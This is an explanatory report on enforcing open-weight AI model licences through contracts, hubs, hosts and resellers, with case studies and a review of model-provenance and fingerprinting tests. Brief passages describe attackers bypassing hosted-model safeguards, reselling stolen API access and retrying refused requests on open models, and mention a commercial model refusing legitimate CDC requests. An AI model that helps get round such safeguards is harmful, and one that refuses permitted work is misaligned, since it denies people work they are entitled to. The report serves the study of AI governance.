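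In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought a phone directory on disc whose terms allowed only non-commercial use, and sold the listings online. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the appeal court enforced the terms. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties, so someone who found the disc in the street could ignore the licence.

The federal appeal court in New York has been stricter. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and in 2022 the court held that its claim was really about copying and so was pre-empted by copyright law. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, went further in X Corp. v. Bright Data, in which the social network X sued a company that had scraped its public posts. Alsup objected that X was using mass terms to build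 a private copyright system over material it did not own.

Pre-emption can also apply to material that has no copyright. Alder could therefore lose both its copyright and contract claims if its weights are too mechanical for copyright but close enough to copyright's subject matter for copyright law to displace the contract.

The risk of copyright preemption varies with the condition. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on harmful uses have the best chance of surviving, because they concern safety, privacy or fraud rather than copying. A promise to pay for commercial use also usually survives, so Moonshot's revenue threshold is probably fairly safe, although Alsup counted X's wish for payment against X. Bans on building a competing model are most at risk, because they give the developer control over copying and adaptation that copyright law may have denied it.

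The reasoning in ProCD is a problem for anyone who wants terms to follow the weights, since the court upheld the contract partly because strangers were free to ignore it. The more people a licence binds without their agreement, the more it resembles copyright and the stronger the case for pre-emption. A negotiated contract between Alder and one customer is unlikely to be pre-empted, but a notice that claims to bind everyone who handles the file looks a lot like the terms that Alsup rejected.

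### Resale

Someone who buys a book can resell it without asking the publisher, because the first sale uses up, or exhausts, the copyright owner's right to control that copy. If this applied to weights, Cedar might be able to sell its copy to Damson free of Alder's control.

The US Supreme Court took a broad view of this rule for patents in Impression Products v. Lexmark (2017). Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and not resell them. Impression Products bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them. The court held that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge ended when Lexmark sold it, whatever the customer had agreed to. Lexmark might still sue the customer under the contract, but it could not sue Impression Products for patent infringement.

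This gives Cedar and Damson limited help because developers usually license weights instead of selling them, and the court did not treat a licence to make or sell a product as a sale. Exhaustion also covers only the item the owner sold. In Bowman v. Monsanto (2013), the same court ruled against a farmer who grew new seed from patented soybeans, because he was making copies. Passing on a model file nearly always makes another copy.

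European law is more generous to buyers of software. In UsedSoft v. Oracle (2012), Oracle's customers had paid a single fee to download and permanently use its programs, under a licence that forbade transfer. UsedSoft bought and resold those licences. The EU's Court of Justice treated the original deals as sales, so Oracle could not stop the resale as long as the first customer made its own copy unusable. If Cedar had paid Alder a single fee for permanent use, it might also be able to transfer its copy, but it could not keep the model and supply ten hosts. It is unclear whether weights count as a computer program, and the ruling matters mainly for paid private licences because a free download involves no fee.

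### Trade secrets

Trade secret law is the strongest tool for a developer that licenses weights privately. It protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and it does not require a human author. It can also bind people the developer never dealt with. Under the US federal statute, Damson is liable if it uses Alder's weights when it knows, or has reason to know, that they came from someone who broke a duty to keep them secret. Even if Damson acquired them innocently, a letter from Alder could give it that knowledge and make it liable for any later use. EU law has a similar rule.

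A trade secret claim is useless for published weights because they are not secret. A leak can also destroy secrecy. Meta released the first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and copies soon spread online. Meta could still have pursued whoever leaked it, but secrecy is hard to restore once thousands of strangers have copies.

A trade secret claim is also weaker against people who never hold the weights. In Silvaco v. Intel (2010), a California appeals court held that a customer who merely runs a program does not "use" its secret source code, just as someone who eats a pie does not use the recipe. Elm and Fir, who only send requests to Damson and receive answers, are probably in the same position. Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering, so it may not stop someone from distilling a model through paid access. US courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid reverse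 engineering.

### When is a new model a derivative?

Cedar might argue that its version is a new model to which Alder's terms don't apply. Whether it is right depends on the licence's wording, which varies.

The Gemma terms and the RAIL template define a derivative in almost the same way. Their definitions cover modifications of the model, works based on it, and any other model made by transferring patterns from its weights or outputs so that the new model performs similarly. Llama's licence refers to "derivative works" without defining them, and has a separate naming rule for models trained with Llama or its outputs. Copyright law instead requires a derivative to be substantially similar to the original.

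| New model | Gemma terms and RAIL template | Llama 4 licence | US copyright, if weights have any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned or quantised | Derivative | Almost certainly a derivative | Probably a copy or derivative |
| Merged | Derivative, with no minimum share | Probably a derivative | Depends on how much of the original remains |
| Adapter file alone | Probably a derivative, as a work based on the model | Unclear, but the naming rule applies | Doubtful, since it contains none of the original weights |
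| Distilled | Derivative if the aim is similar performance | Probably not, but the naming rule applies | Almost certainly neither |

Quantising may change every number in the file, but it is a mechanical conversion, like saving a photo at lower quality. Merging is a harder case. If Cedar averages Alder-1 with nine other models, the Gemma wording would still cover the result. The licences of the other nine might cover it too, and their terms may conflict.

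For distillation, the Gemma definition depends on purpose. It covers someone who sets out to make a small imitation of Gemma, but probably not someone who uses Gemma to clean a dataset and then trains a quite different model on it.

These definitions are still only contract terms. If Cedar publishes a collection of Alder-1's answers and a stranger trains a model on it, the stranger hasn't agreed to them. Henderson and Lemley think contract law won't apply to the stranger, and the developer also usually disclaims ownership of the answers.

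### What a developer could win

Damages for breach of contract normally cover the loss the breach caused. Alder gave its model away, so it may struggle to show that Fir's drones cost it any money. Moonshot would find this easier, since a company above its revenue threshold should have negotiated a paid agreement. Suing Cedar for leaving out the flow-down clause may also be pointless if Cedar has no money.

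Alder would probably prefer a court order requiring Cedar to restore the terms or stop distributing the model. Similarly, in its case against Vizio, Software Freedom Conservancy asks only for an order that Vizio hand over the source code, not for money. US copyright owners can also claim fixed sums of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, without proving a loss, if they registered the work in time. A US developer has to apply for registration before suing, so the Copyright Office would give an early view on whether weights qualify.

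Developers usually threaten to end the licence, but that matters only to someone who needs a licence to use the weights. OpenMDW, a licence written for AI models, ends a user's rights if the user sues over the model. In *For Approval*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's license-review list, one participant argued that this makes it harder for people who believe that weights contain their work to sue AI developers. If using weights requires no permission, losing the licence would matter very little to those people.

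The closest thing to a live dispute over a use restriction in AI involves data, and the owner had a contract with the company it accused. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* describes how Fastcase, which licensed legal data to Alexi, accused Alexi of using it for a generative AI product in breach of the licence. Fastcase ended the licence and sued for breach of contract, misuse of trade secrets and trademark violations. Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to forbid this use, so even the two companies that signed the contract disagree about what it allows.

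### What survives at each link

The claims in this table assume that Cedar dropped Alder's terms, as usually happens.

| Link | Published weights | Privately licensed weights |
|---|---|---|
| First: Cedar alters and redistributes the weights | Contract, if Cedar clicked to accept; copyright, if it exists | Signed contract; trade secret; copyright, if it exists |
| Second: Damson copies the weights onto its servers | Copyright, if it exists; otherwise almost nothing | Trade secret, once Damson knows or should know; copyright, if it exists |
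| Third: Elm relays requests and answers | Almost nothing | Probably nothing, unless Elm knowingly helped with a breach |
| Fourth: Fir uses the answers | Almost nothing | Probably nothing, unless Fir knowingly helped with a breach |

The developer's legal hold weakens most after the second link because Elm and Fir never copy the weights. Even if a court recognized full copyright in weights, it might find that Fir had infringed nothing by sending photographs to Damson and reading the replies. Fir would be at greater legal risk if it downloaded Cedar's version and ran it on its own machines, since it would then be in the same position as Damson.

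If Cedar and everyone after it had kept the terms in their contracts and named Alder as entitled to enforce them, Alder would have a contract claim at all four links. Hosting makes that unlikely. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Beyond the source code*, argues that cloud services preserve licence obligations in theory but hide them from customers in practice.

Alder might also try to hold intermediaries liable for other people's infringement. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court limited such liability for internet service providers in the first half of the year. A model hub is a different kind of business, but the ruling probably makes it harder to hold Birch liable for what Cedar uploads. If Alder complains, Birch may still take the file down without court involvement.

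### Has any developer sued?

Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, even where misuse was clear. No such case seems to have followed by early December 2026. The Douyin case concerned a competitor that copied a model, not a breach of licence terms.

Meta's response to the Llama leak came closest to a formal demand. In March 2023, it began sending copyright takedown notices about unofficial copies. Meta gave up as the model spread and recipients began to contest the notices, so no court had to decide whether copyright protected Llama's weights.

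Developers also have a reason not to sue. Many train on material scraped from websites whose terms forbid it, and they defend this as fair use. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce its own online terms strictly would strengthen the websites' case against it. If it lost, the ruling might weaken every other developer's terms. Henderson and Lemley suggest that similar reasoning may explain why Google has not sued the companies that scrape YouTube.

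## What can hosts, hubs and resellers be made to enforce?

Developers rarely sue over use conditions, so enforcement depends mostly on firms that can act without a court. A hub can withhold a file, and a host can cut off a customer. How far they will do this for a developer depends on what they still need from it. Damson, the hosting company in the invented chain, already has Alder-1 on its servers and can keep running it even if Alder objects. But Damson may want Alder-2 on the day of its release, help from Alder's engineers, or the right to call itself an official partner. Alder can reserve these for hosts that police their customers.

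Enforcement depends heavily on whether the user holds the weights. If Fir, the drone manufacturer, sends its photographs to Damson, Damson can stop Fir within minutes by closing its account. If Fir has its own copy of the weights, nobody can take that copy back.

| Tool | What the intermediary can observe | What it loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Gated download | Who asked for the file and accepted the terms, but nothing after the download | The developer's future uploads |
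| Takedown request | The uploaded files and their stated licence | In the US, its protection from liability if the upload infringes copyright |
| Hosting contract | Accounts, payments and, if it keeps them, requests and answers | Early access, support and official status; for private weights, the model itself |
| Reseller terms | Its own customers and the requests it forwards | Its supply |
| Audit right | Only the records it has kept | The contract that contains the right |
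| Suspension or termination | Whatever led to the complaint | The goodwill of the developer or host that asked |

### Gates and takedowns

Hugging Face lets a publisher gate a model, so that visitors must log in, share their contact details and accept the terms before downloading it. The publisher can approve requests manually or automatically. A gate gives Alder a list of names and its best claim to a contract with Cedar, the fine-tuner. It does little to screen people, since anyone can give a false name, and it doesn't restrict copies that others post. Other publishers have long offered ungated copies of Meta's gated Llama models on the same site.

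Takedown requests rely on copyright. Under US law, a site is generally not liable for infringing material that its users upload if it removes the material promptly once the owner complains. This gives Birch, the hub, a reason to remove a file before checking whether the complaint is valid. But Cedar can send a counter-notice, and Birch will then normally restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless Alder sues. The procedure therefore keeps the file down without a lawsuit only if Cedar does not contest the removal. Alder must also claim copyright in the weights, which copyright may not protect. Meta faced both problems with its notices about the leaked Llama weights.

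Two other developers backed down sooner. In October 2022, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. It called the model's release by Runway, which had also worked on it, a leak. Runway denied any breach, and Stability soon withdrew the request. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu, which turned out to belong to the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an early customer's employee had leaked it. He did not demand its removal, but suggested on the download page that the uploader might consider giving credit.

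Hubs enforce their own rules more firmly than developers' licence conditions. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had made by training an existing model on posts from an abusive message board. The original model had a permissive licence, so Hugging Face was not enforcing any developer's condition.

None of these disputes was about what a downloader later did with a model. Birch would struggle to judge such a complaint, because it can see Cedar's files but not Fir's drones. It could more easily act on a missing licence or credit line, which it can check for on its own site.

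### Contracts with hosts and resellers

A contract with a host can cover much more. Alder supplies the weights early and helps run them. In return, Damson promises to put Alder's use conditions into its own customer terms, investigate complaints and suspend customers who break the rules. Alder may also get the right to audit Damson's records, either itself or through an outside firm. If Damson does none of this, Alder can terminate the contract.

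An audit can only find what Damson has recorded. Many hosts promise business customers that they will not store requests, so an inspector might see who the customers are and how much they use the model, but not what they ask it. Damson could instead check each request automatically as it arrives and keep only the warnings. This would work better for some licence conditions than others. A request to write malware is often recognisable, but a photograph that Fir uses to choose targets may look the same as one that a forester uses to count trees.

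Resellers make it harder for Damson to see individual users, because Elm may appear as a single account with thousands of people behind it. Damson can require Elm to pass on the conditions, identify a customer on request and suspend that customer. If Elm refuses, Damson has to ignore the problem or cut off all of Elm's customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The threat of a cutoff is powerful against a small reseller, but Damson may hesitate to use it against one that brings in much of its revenue.

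A developer that hosts its model can stop its customers' customers from using it. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, a startup that had used its models to build a chatbot for a political group supporting Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president. The chatbot imitated Phillips, and OpenAI's rules banned political campaigning and impersonating people without consent. Delphi took the bot down, although the group had asked it to switch to open-source models. If Delphi had switched in time, OpenAI could not have stopped the bot by suspending the account.

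Termination is a weaker threat when the weights are public, because Damson loses the help and the official status but keeps the file.

### Cursor's unnamed base model

In March 2026, a dispute arose over a model covered by both a public licence and a hosting contract. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, launched a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the launch post presented it as a new Cursor model without naming a base model. An outside developer then found a model identifier in Cursor's traffic that referred to Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot employees publicly questioned whether Cursor was complying with the licence, but *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* reports that they later deleted their posts.

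On 20 March, Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open model. He said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, and that Cursor was following the licence through the terms of the company that ran the model for it (Dataconomy reproduces part of the post). Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted by Willison). Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start.

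The public licence for Kimi K2.5 had much the same attribution duty as the later K3 licence, so a product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue had to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its interface. Cursor's reported revenue was above $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. If the public licence applied, Cursor should have displayed the name in its product, and a line in a blog post would not have been enough. Robinson's figure of a quarter would not have exempted Cursor, because the duty does not depend on how much further training a company does.

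Neither Moonshot nor Fireworks seems to have published the partnership's terms, so it is unclear why Moonshot was satisfied. The explanation that best fits the public statements is that Moonshot gave Fireworks a separate licence that let its customers use Kimi without displaying the name. Alternatively, the terms may have included the duty to display the name, and Moonshot may have overlooked a customer's breach that was also good publicity. The deleted posts don't settle this, but they suggest that some Moonshot staff did not know about the arrangement or did not think it covered Cursor.

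If the first explanation is right, an intermediary's contract replaced a public condition. A developer that owns a model can offer it to the public on one set of terms and to a partner on another. Anyone who compares a product with the public licence may therefore report a breach when a private exemption allows the use. Contracts can also add restrictions, as Databricks' ban on building competitors to Kimi does.

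Alder could privately exempt a valuable customer from its ban on military use, and the public licence would still appear to forbid that use. This would matter more than Moonshot privately waiving its requirement to be credited, because Alder's ban is meant to protect other people and the credit mainly benefits Moonshot. Meta at least discloses that it considers exceptions to its Llama 4 policy.

Moonshot has since relied more on contracts, and under the Kimi K3 licence a company like Fireworks has to negotiate instead of relying on the public terms. Cursor may not need Kimi for much longer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch on hardware from SpaceX, which obtained the right to buy Cursor in April. There is no evidence that the dispute over credit led Cursor to do this.

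### Do companies comply without a lawsuit?

The argument that licences can work without litigation rests on how ordinary companies behave. A large company's lawyers usually read a model's licence before a product ships, because the company has to promise customers that it has the right to sell the product, and anyone who later buys the company will check. A breach can also embarrass a company that depends on software developers' goodwill, as Cursor's critics showed within a day or two. For the largest models, most users need a host, and hosts want to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they sell. On this view, a model developer needs only a plausible legal claim and a few well-placed partners to get its licence followed.

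Some evidence supports this. Cursor quickly admitted the omission without a lawsuit. Wang and colleagues reported 60 licence conflicts to software projects, and eight of the reports led to a fix. Companies don't announce products that their lawyers rejected, so the visible cases probably understate the deterrent effect.

However, these are mostly cases about credit and paperwork, where outsiders can see the breach and the company can easily fix it. Outsiders can't see a breach of a ban on military use, and the company can't easily fix it. A careful lawyer at Fir would probably advise it to keep choosing targets with AI but switch to a model without the ban, such as Gemma 4, which has an Apache 2.0 licence. Alder's condition would then have kept Alder-1 out of targeting but changed nothing about the drones. The companies with the most cautious lawyers are also likely to be the least inclined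 to do anything that a use policy forbids.

Enforcement against harmful uses is much better documented where developers host their own models. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes operations disrupted by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. They included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and an operation in which Chinese undergraduates produced tools for exploiting software flaws. Anthropic could find such users because they sent their requests to Claude. It does not publish Claude's weights, so banning a user also removes their access to the model.

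The law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cautions that Anthropic can see misuse of only its own models. Skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched, so developers' reports of disrupted attacks probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

There seems to be no comparable public record of an independent host suspending a customer for breaking the use policy of an open-weight model's developer. Such suspensions may happen without being made public, but an independent host has less reason than a developer to look for breaches, because it loses a paying customer with each suspension while the developer gets most of the credit.

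### When the buyer rejects the limits

A large buyer can also push back. The best-documented example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which builds data systems for governments. From March 2025, the Department also used Claude Gov, models for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners.

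Those partners agreed to a special usage policy that was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see how the Department used the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only recorded a risk score for each request, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

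Whoever controls the servers can see a hosted model's users, and that is not always the developer. Anthropic knew little more about individual uses than Alder would know about a downloaded copy, though it could still withhold future models.

Stricter technical controls can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the agency to allow the legitimate ones.

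In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". This was in effect a flow-down clause for permissions, and it would have replaced Anthropic's limits along the whole chain. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

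The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Department also barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

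Hegseth had made designations under two different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. On 27 August, Lin struck down one as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

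The dispute was over the terms of a contract, not a breach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to particular military operations. The case therefore can't show whether the two bans would have restrained the Department had they stayed in force. It does show that a condition can cost the developer business. Anthropic puts its losses at billions of dollars, and Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers raised no such concerns.

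Anthropic's partners also risked losing the Department as a customer if they sided with Anthropic's policy, and losing Claude if they sided with the Department's clause. Few intermediaries would choose a supplier's use conditions over a customer that large. A buyer that already held the weights would not have needed to negotiate.

### Illicitly resold access

Some intermediaries have no agreement with anyone. In November 2026, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the attackers combined automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets programs send requests to a hosted model,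 and illegal resellers sell API access without the right to do so.

Microsoft filed a lawsuit in December 2024 accusing a group, which it later named Storm-2139, of collecting customers' exposed login details for its hosted AI services. The group allegedly bypassed the safeguards and sold access to other people, with instructions for producing harmful images.

Such a sale defeats the conditions without anyone copying the weights. The buyer has agreed to nothing, and the host sees the name of a customer whose details were stolen. The host can still monitor requests and close the account, which ends access until the reseller gets another account. Better checks can make these sales more expensive, but probably can't end them while new accounts and stolen details are easy to find.

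Someone with only hosted access to a model can also get something like possession of it through distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's outputs. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw more attempts at this in late 2025, in breach of Google's terms. Google can close the accounts responsible, but it can't use its control of the servers to switch off an imitation that someone has already trained.

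The officials' post mentions open models and illegal resellers together, and the reports of it don't estimate how many attacks used each. Stricter account checks by hosts could stop many attacks if most attackers depend on resold access, but would achieve much less if they mostly use open models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the officials also believe ordinary security measures would prevent nearly all of the attacks they have seen.

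Johnson reports that good hacking software can turn even easily available open models, such as DeepSeek's, into powerful tools. At a hacker conference in November, Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described these models as older, with safeguards that are easy to overcome. When a model refuses a request, attackers can start a new session and try again, which has worked well enough for many of them. A host cannot suspend an attacker who runs such a model on their own machines.

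## Can a developer tell that a product was built on its weights?

Often it can, provided it has the model file or can query the product. Before Alder asks Birch to remove an upload or Damson to close an account, it has to show that the model involved came from Alder-1, and Cedar's new name and MIT label hide that. Sometimes a slip reveals a model's origin, as when a model identifier in Cursor's traffic revealed the base of Composer 2. Otherwise Alder needs a provenance test, which checks whether one model descends from another.

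Which test Alder can use depends on what it can access. Anyone can get the files from Birch and compare Cedar's weights with Alder's. Damson and Elm sell only model outputs, so Alder has to work from those. Fir sells drones and gives outsiders no way to get the weights or query the model.

### Comparing two files

Training a model from scratch starts from random weights, while fine-tuning starts from the weights that earlier training produced. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues use this difference in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) to check whether two models share a starting point. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes a value using its own weights. If two companies train their models separately, there is no reason for unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning adjusts the units' weights but keeps the units in the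 same positions.

The test therefore matches each unit in one model one-to-one with a similar unit in the other and checks whether matched units are in the same positions. With only ten units matched at random, all ten positions would agree about once in 3.6 million tries. The test converts the amount of agreement into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong between unrelated models, and then combines the results from all the layers.

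Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained further on 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third as many as Meta used to train Llama 2. The test correctly classified two models trained on the same data from different random starts as unrelated. It also linked Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, to Meta's Llama 2.

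Measuring the similarity between two sets of weights works less well on its own. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two such measures drop clearly for some fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so a fixed cut-off could miss those versions. Zhu and colleagues got reliable results even from a plain distance between weights, because they compared it with the distances to shuffled copies of the same model.

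Their exact p-values assume that nobody has disguised the file. For other cases, they built a second test that compares how the two models' units respond to the same text. It still works after some disguises and changes of design, and it can find the parts that two models share, such as the layers of Llama 3.1 8B from which Meta made the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Its results behaved like p-values in 141 comparisons of unrelated models, but there is no mathematical guarantee that they always will.

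Comparing the weights of many models can also produce a family tree. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that the distance between two models' weights grows with the number of steps between them in the tree. Birch already has all the files, so it could build such a tree to fill in the ancestry that uploaders leave out.

A family tree of models matters because a positive test shows only that two models share an origin. If Alder had built Alder-1 on a Llama model, every Llama derivative made independently of Alder would also test as related to Alder-1, though Alder would have no claim on any of them.

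### Planting a fingerprint

Alder can also put an identifying mark in the model before releasing it. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes early work that adjusted training so that a network's weights carried a string of ones and zeros, with no loss of accuracy. *SEAL* (2025) notes that many such marks can be read only with access to the weights, so they don't help when the product is a hosted service.

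*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) proposed marking a model by briefly training it to give a set answer to a secret prompt. Alder might choose a meaningless string of characters and train Alder-1 to answer it with "juniper". After the release, Alder could send the string to any service it suspects of using the model. An unrelated model would almost never answer "juniper". In the paper's experiments on 11 models, the planted answers persisted through fine-tuning and the models otherwise behaved normally.

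In later tests, this method's fingerprints often didn't survive changes to the model. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, planted such fingerprints in three models and then altered the models. After fine-tuning, the fingerprint's success rate was 70–80% on one model and zero on the other two. Quantising to 4 bits erased the fingerprint on all three. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased another scheme, Chain&Hash, and that merging quickly erased both schemes.

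Hong and colleagues designed SIMPRINT, a sturdier method that spreads the evidence over 192 ordinary questions, each with two valid answers. A secret list assigns 0 to one answer and 1 to the other, so the model's answers form a 24-byte code. Alder-1 would already answer about half of the questions as required, and a small edit to one layer changes its answers to the rest. The code contains an 8-byte name and spare bytes for correcting errors, so Alder can still recover the name if 8 of the 24 bytes are wrong or 16 are missing. SIMPRINT succeeded in every test of fine-tuning, merging, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and quantising.

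A perfect score is somewhat suspect when a method's inventors run the test, because each team tends to find that its own fingerprint survives and its rivals' fingerprints don't. In tests by Hong and colleagues, a rival method called iSeal scored 10% on an unaltered Llama model and 100% on an unaltered Qwen model. Such a low score on an unaltered model may simply be due to the wrong settings. There seems to be no neutral comparison of all these methods.

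Fingerprints also make false ownership claims possible. If Alder could write the secret list after seeing a product's answers, it could choose a list that made any model's answers spell "Alder". Hong and colleagues therefore require the owner to register the name and the secret with a timestamping service before release. *iSeal* (2025) raises a similar problem with features that developers extract from a finished model, because anyone with access to the model could extract similar features and claim to own it.

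A fingerprint can't help with weights already released publicly without one. It is more useful for private licensing, where Alder could put a different mark in each customer's copy and find out who leaked it. Mistral's Arthur Mensch described the leaked Miqu file as watermarked, which may be how the company knew it came from an early customer.

### Testing the answers alone

If Alder planted no marker in its model and can't get the product's weights, it can still check whether the product's answers resemble its model's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only ordinary access to the suspect product. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect, the supposed parent and several control models, known to be unrelated to the suspect but similar in ability. For each prompt, the tester checks whether the suspect's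 next word matches the parent's and whether it matches each control's.

The test statistic is the match rate, the share of prompts on which two models give the same next word. For each control, the null hypothesis (the assumption being tested) is that the suspect matches the parent no more often than it matches that control. The tester accuses the suspect only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every control.

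Suppose Alder sends 1,000 prompts to Elm's service. The answers match Alder-1 on 420 prompts and match three controls on 350, 320 and 290. The closest control is the hardest to beat. The pooled match rate for that comparison is 0.385, so

z = (0.42 − 0.35) / √(2 × 0.385 × 0.615 / 1,000) ≈ 3.2

This gives a p-value of about 0.0006, and the p-values for the other two controls are far smaller. Because Alder makes three comparisons, it applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. All three pass, so Alder concludes that Elm is selling something made from Alder-1.

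Suppose Elm's service matches Alder-1 on only 380 prompts. The p-value against the closest control is about 0.08, and the accusation fails. If Alder sends 3,000 prompts and the match rates stay the same, the p-value falls to 0.008 and the accusation succeeds, although Elm's model has not changed. The 5% limit guards against bad luck in the choice of prompts, but not against innocent resemblance, which can arise, for example, when both companies trained on much the same text.

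Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect on more than 600 models. With up to 1,000 prompts, about 95% of their accusations were right. As they added prompts, that share fell, while the share of derived models they caught rose to between 80% and 90%. The controls matter even more. With only four randomly chosen controls on their more varied set of models, fewer than 10% of the accusations were right.

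Prompt format also matters, because a hosted product may wrap each question in hidden instructions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared several tests on 770 pairs of models. At a 1% false positive rate, the test from Nikolić and colleagues detected 81.6% of related pairs when every model received plain prompts, but only 19.4% when each model received prompts in its usual format.

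Zhang and colleagues' own test, Stemma, checks whether a model has inherited its parent's mistakes. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which the parent consistently picks a particular wrong option that an unrelated model seldom picks. In one example, a descendant of a Qwen model gave its parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so for 10. Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate when each model received prompts in its usual format.

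*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the order of the training data rather than resemblance. A model memorizes text it saw late in training slightly better than text it saw early. Alder measures the probability the suspect model assigns to samples of Alder's training text, and correlates the results with the order in which Alder-1 saw them. If Alder shuffled its training data, an independently trained model should show no systematic correlation with that order. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of Alder's training run, and the p-values are exact whatever the data contained.

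Tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models gave p-values of at most one in 100 million for all but six. The three models with the weakest results escaped detection, but they were small and fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also suggested that the documentation of one popular research model names the wrong training dataset.

But the correlation is tiny, and detecting it took between 100,000 and 5 million tokens of queries per model. Alder must also have kept a record of the order of its data, and may have to show part of that record to convince anyone else. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a harmless portion, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

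### False accusations add up

A developer that wants to enforce its licence will test many products, most of which were not built on its weights. Suppose Alder screens 10,000 products, 100 of which contain Alder-1, with a test that performs like Stemma. The test flags 88 of those 100, but also about 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the flagged products don't contain Alder-1. Even if Alder tests only 100 products and none contain Alder-1, there is a 63% chance that the test flags at least one.

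Alder can demand stronger evidence. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 5% across 10,000 products, each test needs a false positive rate of one in 200,000. Nobody has shown that Stemma can achieve this. Its benchmark has only 672 unrelated pairs, where a 1% false positive rate means six errors, and that is too few pairs to measure a rate as low as Alder needs. The test based on training order could meet the standard, since its p-values of one in 100 million are far below the required rate.

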